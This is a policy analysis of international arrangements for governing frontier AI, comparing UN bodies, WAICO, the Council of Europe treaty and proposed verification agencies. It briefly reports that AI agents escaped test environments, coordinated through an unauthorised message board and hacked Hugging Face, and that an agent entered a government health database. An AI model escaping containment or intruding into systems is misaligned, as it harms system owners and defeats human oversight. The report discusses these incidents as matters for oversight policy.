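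In July 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of their test environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The panel published an account of the incident within about two months, just as the General Assembly opened in September, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The panel is therefore already doing the narrow job its founders gave it. However, it had to rely on what others disclosed, and a company would have no duty to tell it about a similar incident.

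### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed a new AI organisation at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, and 29 countries signed an agreement to establish it there on 16 July 2026. By comparison, the IAEA took almost three years to get from Eisenhower's speech proposing it to signature. Ma Zhaoxu, China's deputy foreign minister, presented the plan for the AI organisation as a pioneering step in remarks his ministry published in September 2025.

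The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) will be an independent intergovernmental organisation based in Shanghai, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Its mandate is to promote international cooperation and global governance so that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair". Those aims could cover training courses, technical standards or inspections, which would place very different demands on members.

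WAICO starts as a club of 29 states, about 15% of the UN's membership, though its agreement commits it to the purposes of the UN Charter. The founding members include China, Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos. Guterres attended the signing, which gave WAICO some recognition but did not make it part of the UN.

Xinhua's report of the agreement covers the seat, legal form and aims, but not the organs, the voting rule, the members' contributions, the conditions for taking effect or any ratifications. Of these, the voting rule and the contributions would show the most about how much control China has.

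WAICO may still need ratifications before it can act, although Xinhua already calls the 29 signatories founding members. Anyone following the organisation should look first for the number of ratifications its agreement requires, then for a first council meeting and a budget.

### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, adopted the first binding international treaty on AI in May 2024. The EU and eleven non-member countries, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel, took part in the negotiations. Ten parties, including the United States, Britain and the EU, signed the treaty when it opened for signature on 5 September 2024. Canada, Japan, Switzerland and Ukraine signed in 2025.

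Parties to the treaty must ensure that AI use is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The duties apply in full to public authorities and to companies working for them. For all other companies, each government can either apply the treaty's duties directly or address the risks through other measures. The treaty doesn't cover national defence, and governments don't have to apply it to national security. These exceptions made it easier for countries with very different laws to sign, but they leave a government free to require little of a company training a frontier model.

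A Conference of the Parties will discuss how the treaty is working and can make recommendations. It must adopt its rules of procedure by consensus. Each party sets up its own oversight and reports to the conference, which has no inspectors. The Council of Europe supplies the staff, and any party from outside the Council negotiates with it over what share of the costs to pay.

The treaty needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council members, but no particular state has to ratify it. It then enters into force on the first day of the month following a three-month wait. If the fifth ratification came on 10 January, for example, the treaty would take effect on 1 May.

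The EU signed on behalf of its 27 members, which makes the rule a little harder to meet. Its ratification would count toward the five, but not toward the three that must come from Council of Europe members, because the EU is not a member itself. If EU countries continue to leave the treaty to the EU, those three must come from the Council's other 19 members, such as Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine.

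No signatory ratified the treaty in its first year. The Council's treaty office keeps the current count of ratifications. The United States signed under President Biden, but his successor's government rejects global governance of AI. The treaty can take effect without American ratification.

### The calls for something stronger

Speakers raised AI in 128 of 194 statements at the UN General Assembly in September 2026, compared with five delegations four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation. The incidents of that summer were one reason for the increase. During the week of the speeches, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

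On 22 September the Dutch government published a joint call for tighter control of frontier AI. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 21 countries and the European Commission support it. The signatories include the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, the Netherlands, Norway, Finland and Singapore.

They asked companies to accept mandatory tests before releasing a model, involving qualified outside experts with enough access to judge the risks. They asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to consider a new international body that would set standards, verify compliance and bring states together when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds.

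This proposal comes much closer to an agency for frontier AI than the UN panel. But the signatories only asked others to "consider" it. The call created no membership, voting rule or budget, and a country could sign it without changing its laws. A government that signed could also reject the first draft of a treaty without breaking any promise.

The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign the call. Most of the companies that train the leading models are in these countries. Their absence does not show that all six refused. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said in the same week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming presidency of the G20, and France arranged a ministerial meeting of the Security Council on frontier AI for the day after the call came out.

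That meeting, on 23 September, was the Council's first on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. France argued that AI makes dangerous knowledge about cyberattacks, biology and chemistry easier to obtain, which would bring it within the Council's responsibility for international security. Even if the Council accepted that argument, the United States or China could veto any binding measure, and the two countries took opposite positions on global governance at the meeting.

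Two months later, at a conference in Barbados on 23 November, Guterres asked member states to agree "within the next year" on a global framework for managing AI risks, with "independent and credible oversight" (The Times of Israel, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). He has no power to require this, and his term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to decide how hard to press. But the deadline falls early in the Assembly session that will review the Global Digital Compact, when governments will be discussing the future of the panel and the dialogue anyway.

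### The November vote

On 24 November 2026 the General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic and development questions, approved a Russian draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57.

Reports differ on the number of abstentions, though the difference doesn't affect the result. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) gives 47, citing the UN's press release, while Russian outlets give 42. The UN's figure also fits the attendance better. On two other drafts the committee approved at around the same time, 184 and 183 states voted or abstained. The total for the AI draft is 183 with 47 abstentions and 178 with 42.

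The draft's stated purpose was to support the scientific panel and the dialogue. It would confirm the UN's role in discussing non-military AI and call for human rights to be protected throughout an AI system's life. *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, adds that the draft opposes a few countries and companies monopolising AI and calls for wider access for developing countries. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua sponsored it with Russia. Brazil, India and China voted in favour.

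The United States opposed the text, saying it favoured certain technologies and approaches. Ireland, speaking for the EU, objected that the text departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before governments had discussed the substance. Canada, which also spoke for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural. Britain said the vote itself proved there was no consensus. A Russian diplomat, Dmitry Chumakov, dismissed such arguments as pretexts for delaying important decisions, especially on sharing technology.

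The vote is a poor measure of support for overseeing frontier AI. Canada, Australia and Norway had all signed the September call for a possible new body but opposed the Russian draft. India and China had not signed the call but supported the draft. The draft dealt mainly with access to technology and the UN's role, so a government could support it while opposing inspections of its own laboratories.

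Some states outside the two camps were also uneasy. Mexico voted yes but asked the others to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given the panel and the dialogue. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to take a real part in the second dialogue.

The full Assembly was due to vote on the draft in December. The same 193 states sit in the committee and the Assembly, so the Assembly rarely reverses a committee's decision. If the Assembly adopts the text, it will be a non-binding recommendation. The panel's terms passed without a vote in August 2025, but members are now openly divided even over a resolution to support the panel.

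### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States accepted its most direct AI arrangement with China while opposing a larger role for the UN. On 25 September 2026, after President Trump's summit with Xi Jinping, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on the technology's risks and benefits. The same fact sheet included a channel for the two governments to communicate about incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had focused on the channel in talks with Chinese officials the weekend before.

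The US and Chinese governments don't use the same name for the dialogue. According to the White House, both agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers. China's statement of 26 September refers to the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", the Express Tribune reported. The difference could be just a matter of taste, but it would become a real disagreement if one side wanted to discuss only the most advanced systems and the other wanted to discuss AI in general, including access to advanced chips.

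The arrangement has only two members, so each can block anything, and either could let it lapse. The fact sheet is a political commitment, and each government can staff the channel with its own officials. The two countries held one round of AI talks in Geneva in May 2024 and no second round before President Biden left office. In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons.

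Berkowitz points out that it isn't clear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each government would have to tell the other. Suppose an AI agent built by an American company breaks into a Chinese hospital's computers during a test. Beijing might think it was under attack, and a quick explanation from Washington could prevent retaliation. But the company would first have to tell Washington what happened, and Beijing would have to believe the explanation. The channel won't help much without rules on when companies report to their own governments.

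The fact sheet set a deadline of November 2026 for the dialogue's next meeting. A regular schedule, named officials on both sides and a shared definition of an incident would be better evidence of progress than the announcement.

### What the governments want

**The United States** wants other countries to adopt American AI technology and standards. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* traces this to the administration's AI Action Plan and an order on AI exports, both from July 2025. According to the plan, international efforts often promote "burdensome regulations" and are open to Chinese influence. At the Security Council in September 2026, Kratsios accepted that governments should talk about AI but said their talks "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The dialogue with Beijing fits this position because it gives no outside organisation authority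 over American companies. Trump told the General Assembly that the United States was well ahead of China and everyone else and intended to stay ahead.

**China** presents AI mainly as an issue of development and fair access. When the Assembly appointed the scientific panel, the Chinese representative asked the panel to treat capacity-building (helping countries develop their own skills and equipment) as a "core issue". Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, told a group of states that cooperate on capacity-building that global governance had to keep up with the technology (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, *Remarks by China's Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong*, 2026). At the Security Council in September, he called for limits on AI and close cooperation on safety. The Russian technology site CNews reports that he accused "some major powers" of wanting to keep their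 lead through monopoly and digital hegemony. But China did not sign the call for a body that could verify compliance, so its support for limits is hard to interpret until it comments on a specific inspection power.

**European governments** have put more weight on independent science and on rules for companies. The EU welcomed the panel's terms in 2025 and said it had consistently prioritized the panel's scientific independence. Britain wanted the experts to publish how they would use evidence and handle disagreements. Germany, Spain, the Netherlands, Norway and Finland have gone further, asking for mandatory testing and raising the possibility of an international verifier. France and Britain share much of the concern but didn't sign that request. France has also promoted smaller groups. According to the United Nations, France pointed to the Global Partnership on AI, which it had launched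 with Canada, at the Security Council in September 2025.

**Developing countries** mostly negotiate through the Group of 77, a bloc of more than 130 states that often speaks jointly with China. The bloc wants a full part in writing the rules and help building skills and infrastructure. In 2025 it said it had shown "considerable flexibility" over the panel's terms and warned others not to mistake this for giving up its priorities. The Group of 77 (2026) later asked for a merit-based selection process that also ensured regional diversity. It regretted the American demand for a vote. The members don't always agree. In November, Cuba supported the Russian draft, Zambia abstained and Paraguay voted against it.

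A government that calls for "AI governance" may therefore mean inspections of frontier laboratories, cheaper access to computing power or a larger role for the UN. The September call and the November draft attracted different supporters because they contained different demands. Nobody has yet presented these governments with a single text offering both verification and access, so their votes don't show whether they would accept one in exchange for the other.

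### The arrangements side by side

The table leaves out Guterres's request for a framework because governments have not agreed to it. It shows the Russian draft as the committee approved it, before the vote in the full Assembly.

| Arrangement | Mandate | Members | Decision rule | Resources | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | Summarise research on non-military AI | 40 experts, appointed February 2026 | Left to the panel | Existing UN resources and donations | Advice only |
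| UN Global Dialogue | Discuss AI governance each year | All UN members, with companies and other groups | None; the co-chairs write a summary | Existing UN resources and donations | None on governments |
| WAICO | Promote cooperation and global governance | 29 signatories, July 2026 | Not given in Xinhua's report | Not given in Xinhua's report | An international agreement; its rule for taking effect is not in Xinhua's report |
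| Council of Europe convention | Keep AI use consistent with human rights, democracy and law | States that ratify, and the EU if it does | The parties adopt their procedure by consensus | Council staff, and payments from outside parties | Binding after five ratifications; none in its first year |
| Call on frontier AI | Ask for testing and consider a body to verify compliance | 21 countries and the European Commission | None | None | Political statement |
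| Russian draft resolution | Support the UN's role and wider access to AI | Approved 79 to 57 in committee | Majority vote | None of its own reported | Recommendation, if the Assembly adopts it |
| US–China dialogue and channel | Discuss risks and benefits, and communicate about incidents | Two governments | Both must agree | Each government's own officials | Political commitment |

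## How proposed frontier AI agencies would settle their terms

The governments behind the September 2026 call asked others only to consider a body that could verify compliance, so the detailed plans for one come from researchers. In 2023, Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. A country would be certified if its own rules for AI developers met an international standard, and certified countries would restrict trade with uncertified ones. Later plans also use trade, especially in AI chips, to persuade countries to join.

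Most plans define the agency's mandate by how much computing a developer uses to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are basic arithmetic steps in a computer. Inspectors can count these steps more easily than they can judge a model's abilities, which nobody can reliably predict before training. But Scholefield and colleagues found wide disagreement about where regulation should start. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would start at 10²¹ FLOP, Trager's group at 10²⁴ and the campaign group PauseAI at 10²⁵. The highest figure is 10,000 times the lowest, so two governments could both support an AI agency and expect it to inspect very different numbers of companies.

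### A draft built around Washington and Beijing

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group, drafted a fifteen-article treaty. It would halt progress towards artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at every mental task, until researchers know how to build it safely. They think this could take decades, and they accept that neither the United States nor China was worried enough in 2025 to sign.

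#### What the agency could forbid

Under the draft, nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval, and smaller ones do not. The 10²⁴ limit is strict, because developers had already trained 50 to 100 models above it by mid-2025. Owners could keep running those models but could give them only limited further training.

The draft also restricts research into better training methods and AI chips. The computation needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen about threefold a year, so a fixed limit would become weaker without these restrictions. After three years at that rate, 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what had taken 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the start.

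Inspectors can enforce these rules only if they know where the chips are. Owners would have to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, in a declared and monitored building. At realistic efficiency, 16 of these chips carry out about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. The time they need to reach each threshold is therefore

10²² ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 630,000 seconds, or about a week

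10²⁴ ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 63 million seconds, or about two years

The owner of a small unmonitored cluster could pass the lower threshold quickly but would find it impractical to break the ban.

#### Who would decide

An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its only initial members. Both would have to agree before the Council could adopt a budget, appoint the director-general or send inspectors to a suspected site. The staff of a Coalition Technical Body would do the daily work of keeping the register of chips, approving chip transfers, listing the permitted training methods and testing new models. They could also order a developer to pause a training run. Either Council member could veto any of these decisions.

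In an emergency the director-general could tighten a threshold at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both governments approved it. Scher and colleagues see this requirement for joint approval as a protection, since neither government could loosen the limits alone. But if training methods keep improving despite the research ban, an unchanged limit becomes looser in practice. Either government could let that happen by refusing to approve a lower one.

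A training run between the two thresholds would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both present at the site. The rule covers every member country, so a Brazilian university training a medium-sized model would need both signatures.

The United States and China would themselves have more protection from inspectors, because the Council must agree to every challenge inspection (a short-notice visit to a suspected site) and each could block one on its own territory. Scher and colleagues modelled these visits on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. The draft partly makes up for this by giving both countries everything the technical body collects, which they can compare with their own intelligence. Other members have no right to see all of it.

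The two Council members would pay all the dues, on a scale both had accepted. Membership would be cheap for everyone else, but the agency would depend on two governments, either of which could block the budget.

#### Taiwan

The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the main processors in the most advanced AI chips, but Taiwan would have trouble signing a treaty that China helps to lead. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's nuclear arrangement. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty but considers itself bound by its principles, and it admits IAEA inspectors under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States. Taiwan could make a similar declaration on AI and open its chip factories to inspection.

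The nuclear arrangement may be hard to copy, because China has one vote among 35 on the IAEA's board but would have a veto over the AI agency's technical body. China could block a similar arrangement for AI, or accept it only if the wording described Taiwan as part of China. Without one, the draft's trade rules would normally stop members from selling chipmaking equipment to Taiwan, and the main source of AI chips would be outside the system meant to track them.

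#### How other countries would join

Scher and colleagues expect nearly every other state to follow the two powers. Members could buy AI chips, while sellers would normally have to refuse non-members. The draft also allows sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes against AI hardware in both member and non-member countries. Members would agree not to treat a measured strike as an act of aggression.

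Countries that joined would have little say. They could attend Council debates by invitation, send a representative to the division that classifies research, and take part in a review conference every three years. They could suggest amendments, but an amendment would bind every member country once the Council's members agreed to it. A country that disliked the result could leave after a year's notice. During that year it would have to disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment or hand them over, so leaving would be impractical for most countries with an AI industry.

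### Plans that build on existing institutions

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024, released more widely in July 2025) starts from national regulators instead of a treaty between rivals. Its proposed International AI Agency would have two jobs, like the IAEA: spreading the benefits of AI and checking that countries follow agreed safeguards. The agency would grow out of the network of AI safety institutes, which would first test frontier models together, then agree on safeguards at AI summits, and only later monitor compliance and try out inspections of data centres.

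A separate Secure Chips Agreement would apply pressure by barring countries without a certified system of regulation from importing advanced chips. Its members would start by giving each chip an identity number in a shared registry, then track changes of ownership and carry out random audits. The threat should work well against a country that imports all its chips, but less well against China, which has begun to produce its own. Belfield also warns that his plans depend on frontier AI continuing to need enormous amounts of computing. If developers found a method that needed far less, controlling chips would give governments much less influence.

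Scholefield and colleagues would give the safety institutes more authority. Under their conditional treaty, developers above a computing threshold would have to accept audits of their models, information security and management. The network of institutes could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. The treaty would not require a new headquarters, but the institutes would need a rule for settling disagreements, such as whether a developer could continue if the American institute approved its model and the British one objected.

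Scholefield and colleagues also note that current tests can't certify a model as safe, which makes the burden of proof an important part of any mandate. Luca Righetti, who researches these tests, wants them to be clear enough to convince policymakers that a model is dangerous. Miotti and Wasil would make developers prove that their models are safe. While the tests remain inconclusive, most development would continue under Righetti's approach and stop under Miotti and Wasil's.

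*A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, November 2026) argues that governments can limit how companies develop and release frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Just Security's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* page also lists an article, labelled Part I, arguing that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China. Even if both governments accepted this, they would still have to agree on the threshold, the inspectors and who pays.

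### What an AI body needs instead of troops

An AI agency's main resources would belong to companies as well as governments. The table shows who holds each resource and who could withhold it.

| Resource | Who holds it | Who could withhold it |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and other expert staff | Mostly AI companies, and some public institutes | Employers that pay more, and governments that refuse visas or security clearance |
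| Access to data centres | Cloud and AI companies | The owner or the host government |
| Access to models, training code and data | Developers | The developer, or a government that treats them as secret |
| Chip records | Chip designers, factories and sellers | Those companies and the governments that regulate them |
| Secure testing computers | Companies and governments with large data centres | Chip suppliers and the host government |
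| Intelligence on hidden sites | National intelligence services | Each government |

Occasional visits to data centres would not be enough, because 100,000 H100s could reach the banned 10²⁴ FLOP in less than three hours by Scher and colleagues' figures. They therefore propose stationing inspectors at large sites and using cameras and measurements of power and network traffic. Secret sites would be harder to inspect in time, because a government would have 24 hours to admit inspectors after the Council ordered a challenge inspection, and 10,000 chips could complete a banned run in about 28 hours. Even a cooperative government might need a new law to make companies admit foreign inspectors, as the United States did for its chemical plants in 1998.

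Chip records should be easier to collect because few companies make the chips. Belfield points out that many production steps have only one to three suppliers worldwide. By comparison, each of the goods covered by nuclear export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. But sales records don't show where smuggled chips ended up, and Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Their draft treaty gives members 120 days to register every large cluster, while an appendix allows up to two years to find the smallest ones. Some members could therefore break the treaty within months of it taking effect, even while trying to comply.

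The agency and developers would have to agree on whose computers to use for testing. If the agency tests a model on the developer's machines, the developer may learn what the tests are and train its next model to pass them. If the agency uses its own machines, the developer has to trust it with an expensive model that other governments would like to steal. Scher and colleagues would allow tests at the agency's facilities or in monitored data centres, and would bar governments from accessing another country's model without the owner's permission. Companies will probably want proof that the agency is secure before they hand anything over.

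Expert staff may be an AI agency's scarcest resource. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers. An agency that wanted 250 of them would have to attract one in twenty, probably for much lower pay. Their draft would shrink the pool further, because both the country that requests a challenge inspection and the country that receives it must approve the inspectors. A halt on research might help by leaving many experts out of work. An agency could then hire some of them, much as a centre that governments set up in 1994 paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful research.

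### Which countries should start it

#### A two-state core

The United States and China train most frontier models, so an agreement that suits both would cover most of what an agency needs to control. Two governments can also change the rules faster than twenty, which matters when the technology changes every few months.

However, other countries could continue developing frontier AI. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading Chinese company would catch up in about six months if America paused alone, and that the next developer would take perhaps a couple of years if both countries paused without controlling development elsewhere. They argue that other states would join to get access to chips and because of pressure from America and China, and that the Council could admit more members.

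That reply is convincing for countries that only buy chips. It is weaker for the Netherlands, where the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines is based, and for South Korea, which produces much of the specialised memory. The two powers need help from both countries from the first day. It would be safer to offer the Netherlands and South Korea seats during the drafting than to expect them to accept the text afterwards.

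#### A coalition of the willing

The 21 countries behind the September 2026 call could start without waiting for other countries. They could agree on tests, train inspectors and open their data centres to one another. This experience would be useful to a larger agency later.

But most of the leading developers are outside those countries, and a coalition can't send inspectors to a laboratory in California or Hangzhou. Still, most companies would probably cooperate if they had to pass its tests before selling in Germany, Canada and Australia. That would give the coalition real influence over the models that companies release, but much less over models that they train and use only in their home countries. Internal use can also cause harm. The agents that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, for example, escaped from a developer's test environment. A coalition is therefore a reasonable way to start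 product testing, but it would struggle to enforce a limit on training.

#### Universal membership

Developers can move to any country with chips and electricity, so a limit on training eventually has to apply almost everywhere. A post on the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog argues that no single state or group of companies can close the gaps between national rules.

The main objection is that most governments have no frontier developer to inspect and could outvote the few that do. Those few might then stay out, as industrial states did with the seabed treaty. Founders can reduce this risk with a double majority that protects the countries with large data centres. They could also offer poorer members computing power and training, as Belfield's two-part mandate would allow. These terms seem workable for an agency that tests models and reports on risks, but the United States and China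 would probably want more control over a ban on large training runs than a shared vote gives them.

Founders can also move from one model to another. Scher and colleagues propose starting with two states and aiming for worldwide participation, while Belfield proposes starting with allies. Either way, countries that join later will probably ask to change the text, as they did at the IAEA.

### Questions still without answers

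Scher and colleagues' draft has no article on signature, ratification or entry into force, although several of its deadlines run from the day the treaty takes effect. Founders would presumably require both the United States and China to ratify. Requiring the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan to ratify too would bring in important parts of the chip industry, but would also let any of the three hold up the treaty. Founders would have to decide whether the agency could work without them, or whether the treaty should give them other reasons to join.

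The draft doesn't cover what happens if the Council's two members disagree about money. A rule that continues the previous year's budget would keep inspectors at work during a dispute, but it wouldn't help in the first year, when there would be no earlier budget to continue.

It also leaves much of the detail to annexes that governments would write later, including a precise definition of an AI chip and the methods for monitoring factories. The text doesn't make clear who would approve these annexes or whether the treaty could take effect without them. An unfinished annex is delaying the Pandemic Agreement.

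Another gap in the draft is that the agency could test existing models only if their owners trained them further. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that running the models of the time would not obviously do much to speed up the creation of superintelligence. They accept that once a model can do a large share of AI research, the agency would have to monitor how people use it as well as how they train it. That would require more inspectors and much more intrusive access, and the draft has no plan for either.

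They also do not settle how the halt would end. They suggest waiting for a long record of success in making AI systems safe, but the treaty has no expiry date and does not specify who would judge that record. Ending the halt would need the Council's consent, so either the United States or China could keep it in place indefinitely. A government that expected to gain most from superintelligence would want to know the test for ending the halt before agreeing to it.

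## Would a frontier AI body stall in the same way?

A frontier AI agency could begin as a treaty open to every UN member, as an agreement between the United States and China, or as a coalition that leaves out one or both of them. In September 2026 the Center on International Cooperation saw governments working at all three levels at once. The table compares the three paths on each founding task.

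| Task | UN-wide treaty | US–China core | Coalition without one or both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Hardest task: members want different things from one text | Hardest task: each would have to let the other check its developers | Fairly easy, because members already want testing |
| Members, seats and votes | Slow, but a vote can settle it | Simple, with a veto for each | Fairly easy until a large state asks to join |
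| Staff, money and access | Host states can withhold access | The two governments could supply nearly everything | Hardest task: most leading developers are outside |
| Taking effect | Can be quick, but perhaps without the states that matter | Possible without ratification | Quick |

### A UN-wide treaty

Governments would first have to agree on what the treaty was for. At the General Assembly in September 2026, Türkiye proposed a UN convention, Singapore a framework convention, Germany mandatory testing and incident reporting, and Austria an instrument on autonomous weapons, according to *Look to the Skies*, an essay published that November. The Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) recommends a single framework instrument with annexes. It would cover the testing of frontier models, poorer countries' access to AI, and ways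 to make national rules compatible.

The closest precedent is the Pandemic Agreement, whose members adopted a framework and then stalled on the annex setting out their obligations to one another. An AI treaty would need a similar annex specifying which models developers must submit for testing and what poorer countries receive in return.

The two sides in the pandemic talks each have something the other needs. A dangerous pathogen can appear anywhere, so almost any country may one day hold samples that drug companies want. Most countries, however, have no frontier AI developer. They can offer customers, electricity and minerals, but a company can often find those elsewhere. They would have less to trade for access to frontier AI, so the states that host developers would have less reason to keep negotiating. If the majority then adopted a strong text by vote, the result could look like the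 seabed treaty of 1982, which came close to taking effect without the states whose companies it was meant to regulate.

American ratification would be especially hard. Two thirds of the Senate must approve a treaty. Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* says Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 seats after the November 2026 elections, so they would need at least 11 Republicans if every senator voted. The president must then ratify the treaty, and Congress can't override his refusal as it can his veto of an ordinary law. President Trump has declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Unless he changes his mind, no UN-wide treaty will include the United States before his term ends in January 2029.

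### A core of the United States and China

Two governments could settle seats, votes and dues in a few meetings, and the United States and China are already talking. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected their new dialogue to include exchanging methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying that they agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision made with AI. VOA found that no written statement from the talks included that agreement.

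An agency would need much more than this. Each government would have to let the other, or a joint staff, check what its leading companies were doing, so this path would probably stall over the mandate. The Baruch Plan is the nearest historical case. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one of them, Boudreaux and colleagues concluded that Moscow rejected the plan because it looked like an attempt to make American dominance permanent. They expect rivals to see an AI proposal the same way if it locks in one country's lead.

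The leader's head start is shorter now than in 1946, when the United States was three years ahead of the Soviet Union. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) puts the American lead over China in AI models at about seven months. With such a small gap, neither side would have to give up much more than the other, which should make a staged agreement easier to write. But agreement is harder in another way, because Washington and Moscow had each proposed a treaty in 1946, while neither Washington nor Beijing has proposed an agency that could inspect them both.

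The 1972 interim agreement on missiles between the United States and the Soviet Union may be a better model for a first step. It took two and a half years to negotiate and froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years, with each side checking the other mainly by satellite. Satellites can also identify a very large data centre by its buildings and power supply, but they can't show what its computers are doing. The parties to a similar AI agreement could therefore count large sites fairly easily, but they could not enforce a limit on training without putting people or instruments inside.

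### A coalition without one or both

Britain is trying to lead the third path, though it hopes everyone will join. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, to sign a "Manchester compact" on AI at the summit Britain will host on 27–28 November 2027. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* lists four safeguards he has proposed: humans keep control of AI systems, developers disclose risks and report incidents, independent experts assess how companies manage those risks, and AI benefits the public.

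The G20 includes the United States and China and works by consensus, so either could block the compact. British officials seem to know this. enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek account of a Politico investigation, quotes a senior figure who thinks Britain will need something close to a "coalition of the willing". It adds that few people know what form the compact will take. The G20 also leaves out the Netherlands and Taiwan, whose companies are essential to making advanced chips.

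A coalition could probably agree on a text and bring it into force quickly, as the founders of the International Criminal Court did without the United States, Russia or China. But the Court has plenty of cases from its own members, while a coalition without the United States and China would have few frontier training runs on its territory. Its agency could therefore operate, but it could not do the main job of a frontier AI body.

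*Look to the Skies* suggests aviation as a more hopeful model. Governments wrote the founding treaty of the International Civil Aviation Organization in Chicago in 1944, ran a provisional organisation from 1945 and opened the permanent one in 1947. The Soviet Union did not join until 1970, but the organisation could manage without it because any airline that wants to fly abroad has to enter the airspace of countries that apply the rules. An AI developer, by contrast, can train a model and use it internally without selling it abroad.

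If the coalition included one of the two powers, it would cover more developers, but the other power would probably see it as a rival camp. Two such groups already exist, although neither inspects anyone. *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026) reports that China's WAICO had grown from 29 signatories to 38 by August 2026, and that Washington was drafting a letter telling 35 countries they could not belong to both camps. The American-led group, Pax Silica, deals with the supply of chips and minerals and had 24 members. In the same month, aicentral.blog's *Tug-of-War* found that only Kazakhstan had joined both.

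A club that controls chip exports would resemble the Nuclear Suppliers Group, but the Soviet Union was one of that group's seven founders and helped enforce its limits. A club without China would give China another reason to build its own chips.

### Reasons to expect a stall

#### The rivals disagree about whether the body should exist

If Washington wants no agency at all, changing the seats or the budget will not persuade it to join. This is the strongest reason to expect a UN-wide treaty to stall, at least until 2029. It applies less to a narrow arrangement between the two powers, because the Trump administration has accepted a channel for incidents and an exchange of testing methods.

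The American position could also change, as Moscow's did when it dropped its objection to nuclear talks within a year of insisting on it. Wiblin reports that four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, want to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. But public support can lead to a treaty only if a president is willing to negotiate one. China's support for limits on AI is also untested, because nobody has shown Beijing a draft treaty that includes inspections.

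Governments outside the two powers also disagree about how much AI matters. Chatham House, a British research institute, argues that this leads them to set different budgets and accept different trade-offs. That would slow a UN-wide treaty more than a coalition, which can leave out governments that consider AI less important.

#### Verification is intrusive

*Treaty-Following AI*, an article on how AI agents might be built to obey treaties, says two of the main hurdles to AI agreements are that states may find compliance monitoring unpalatable and that states, or AI agents working for them, could exploit loopholes. Safety cooperation has a similar problem. In a study Hatz describes, Ding found that countries needed a lot of trust before they could help each other with complex nuclear safety technology, because helping meant exposing sensitive information.

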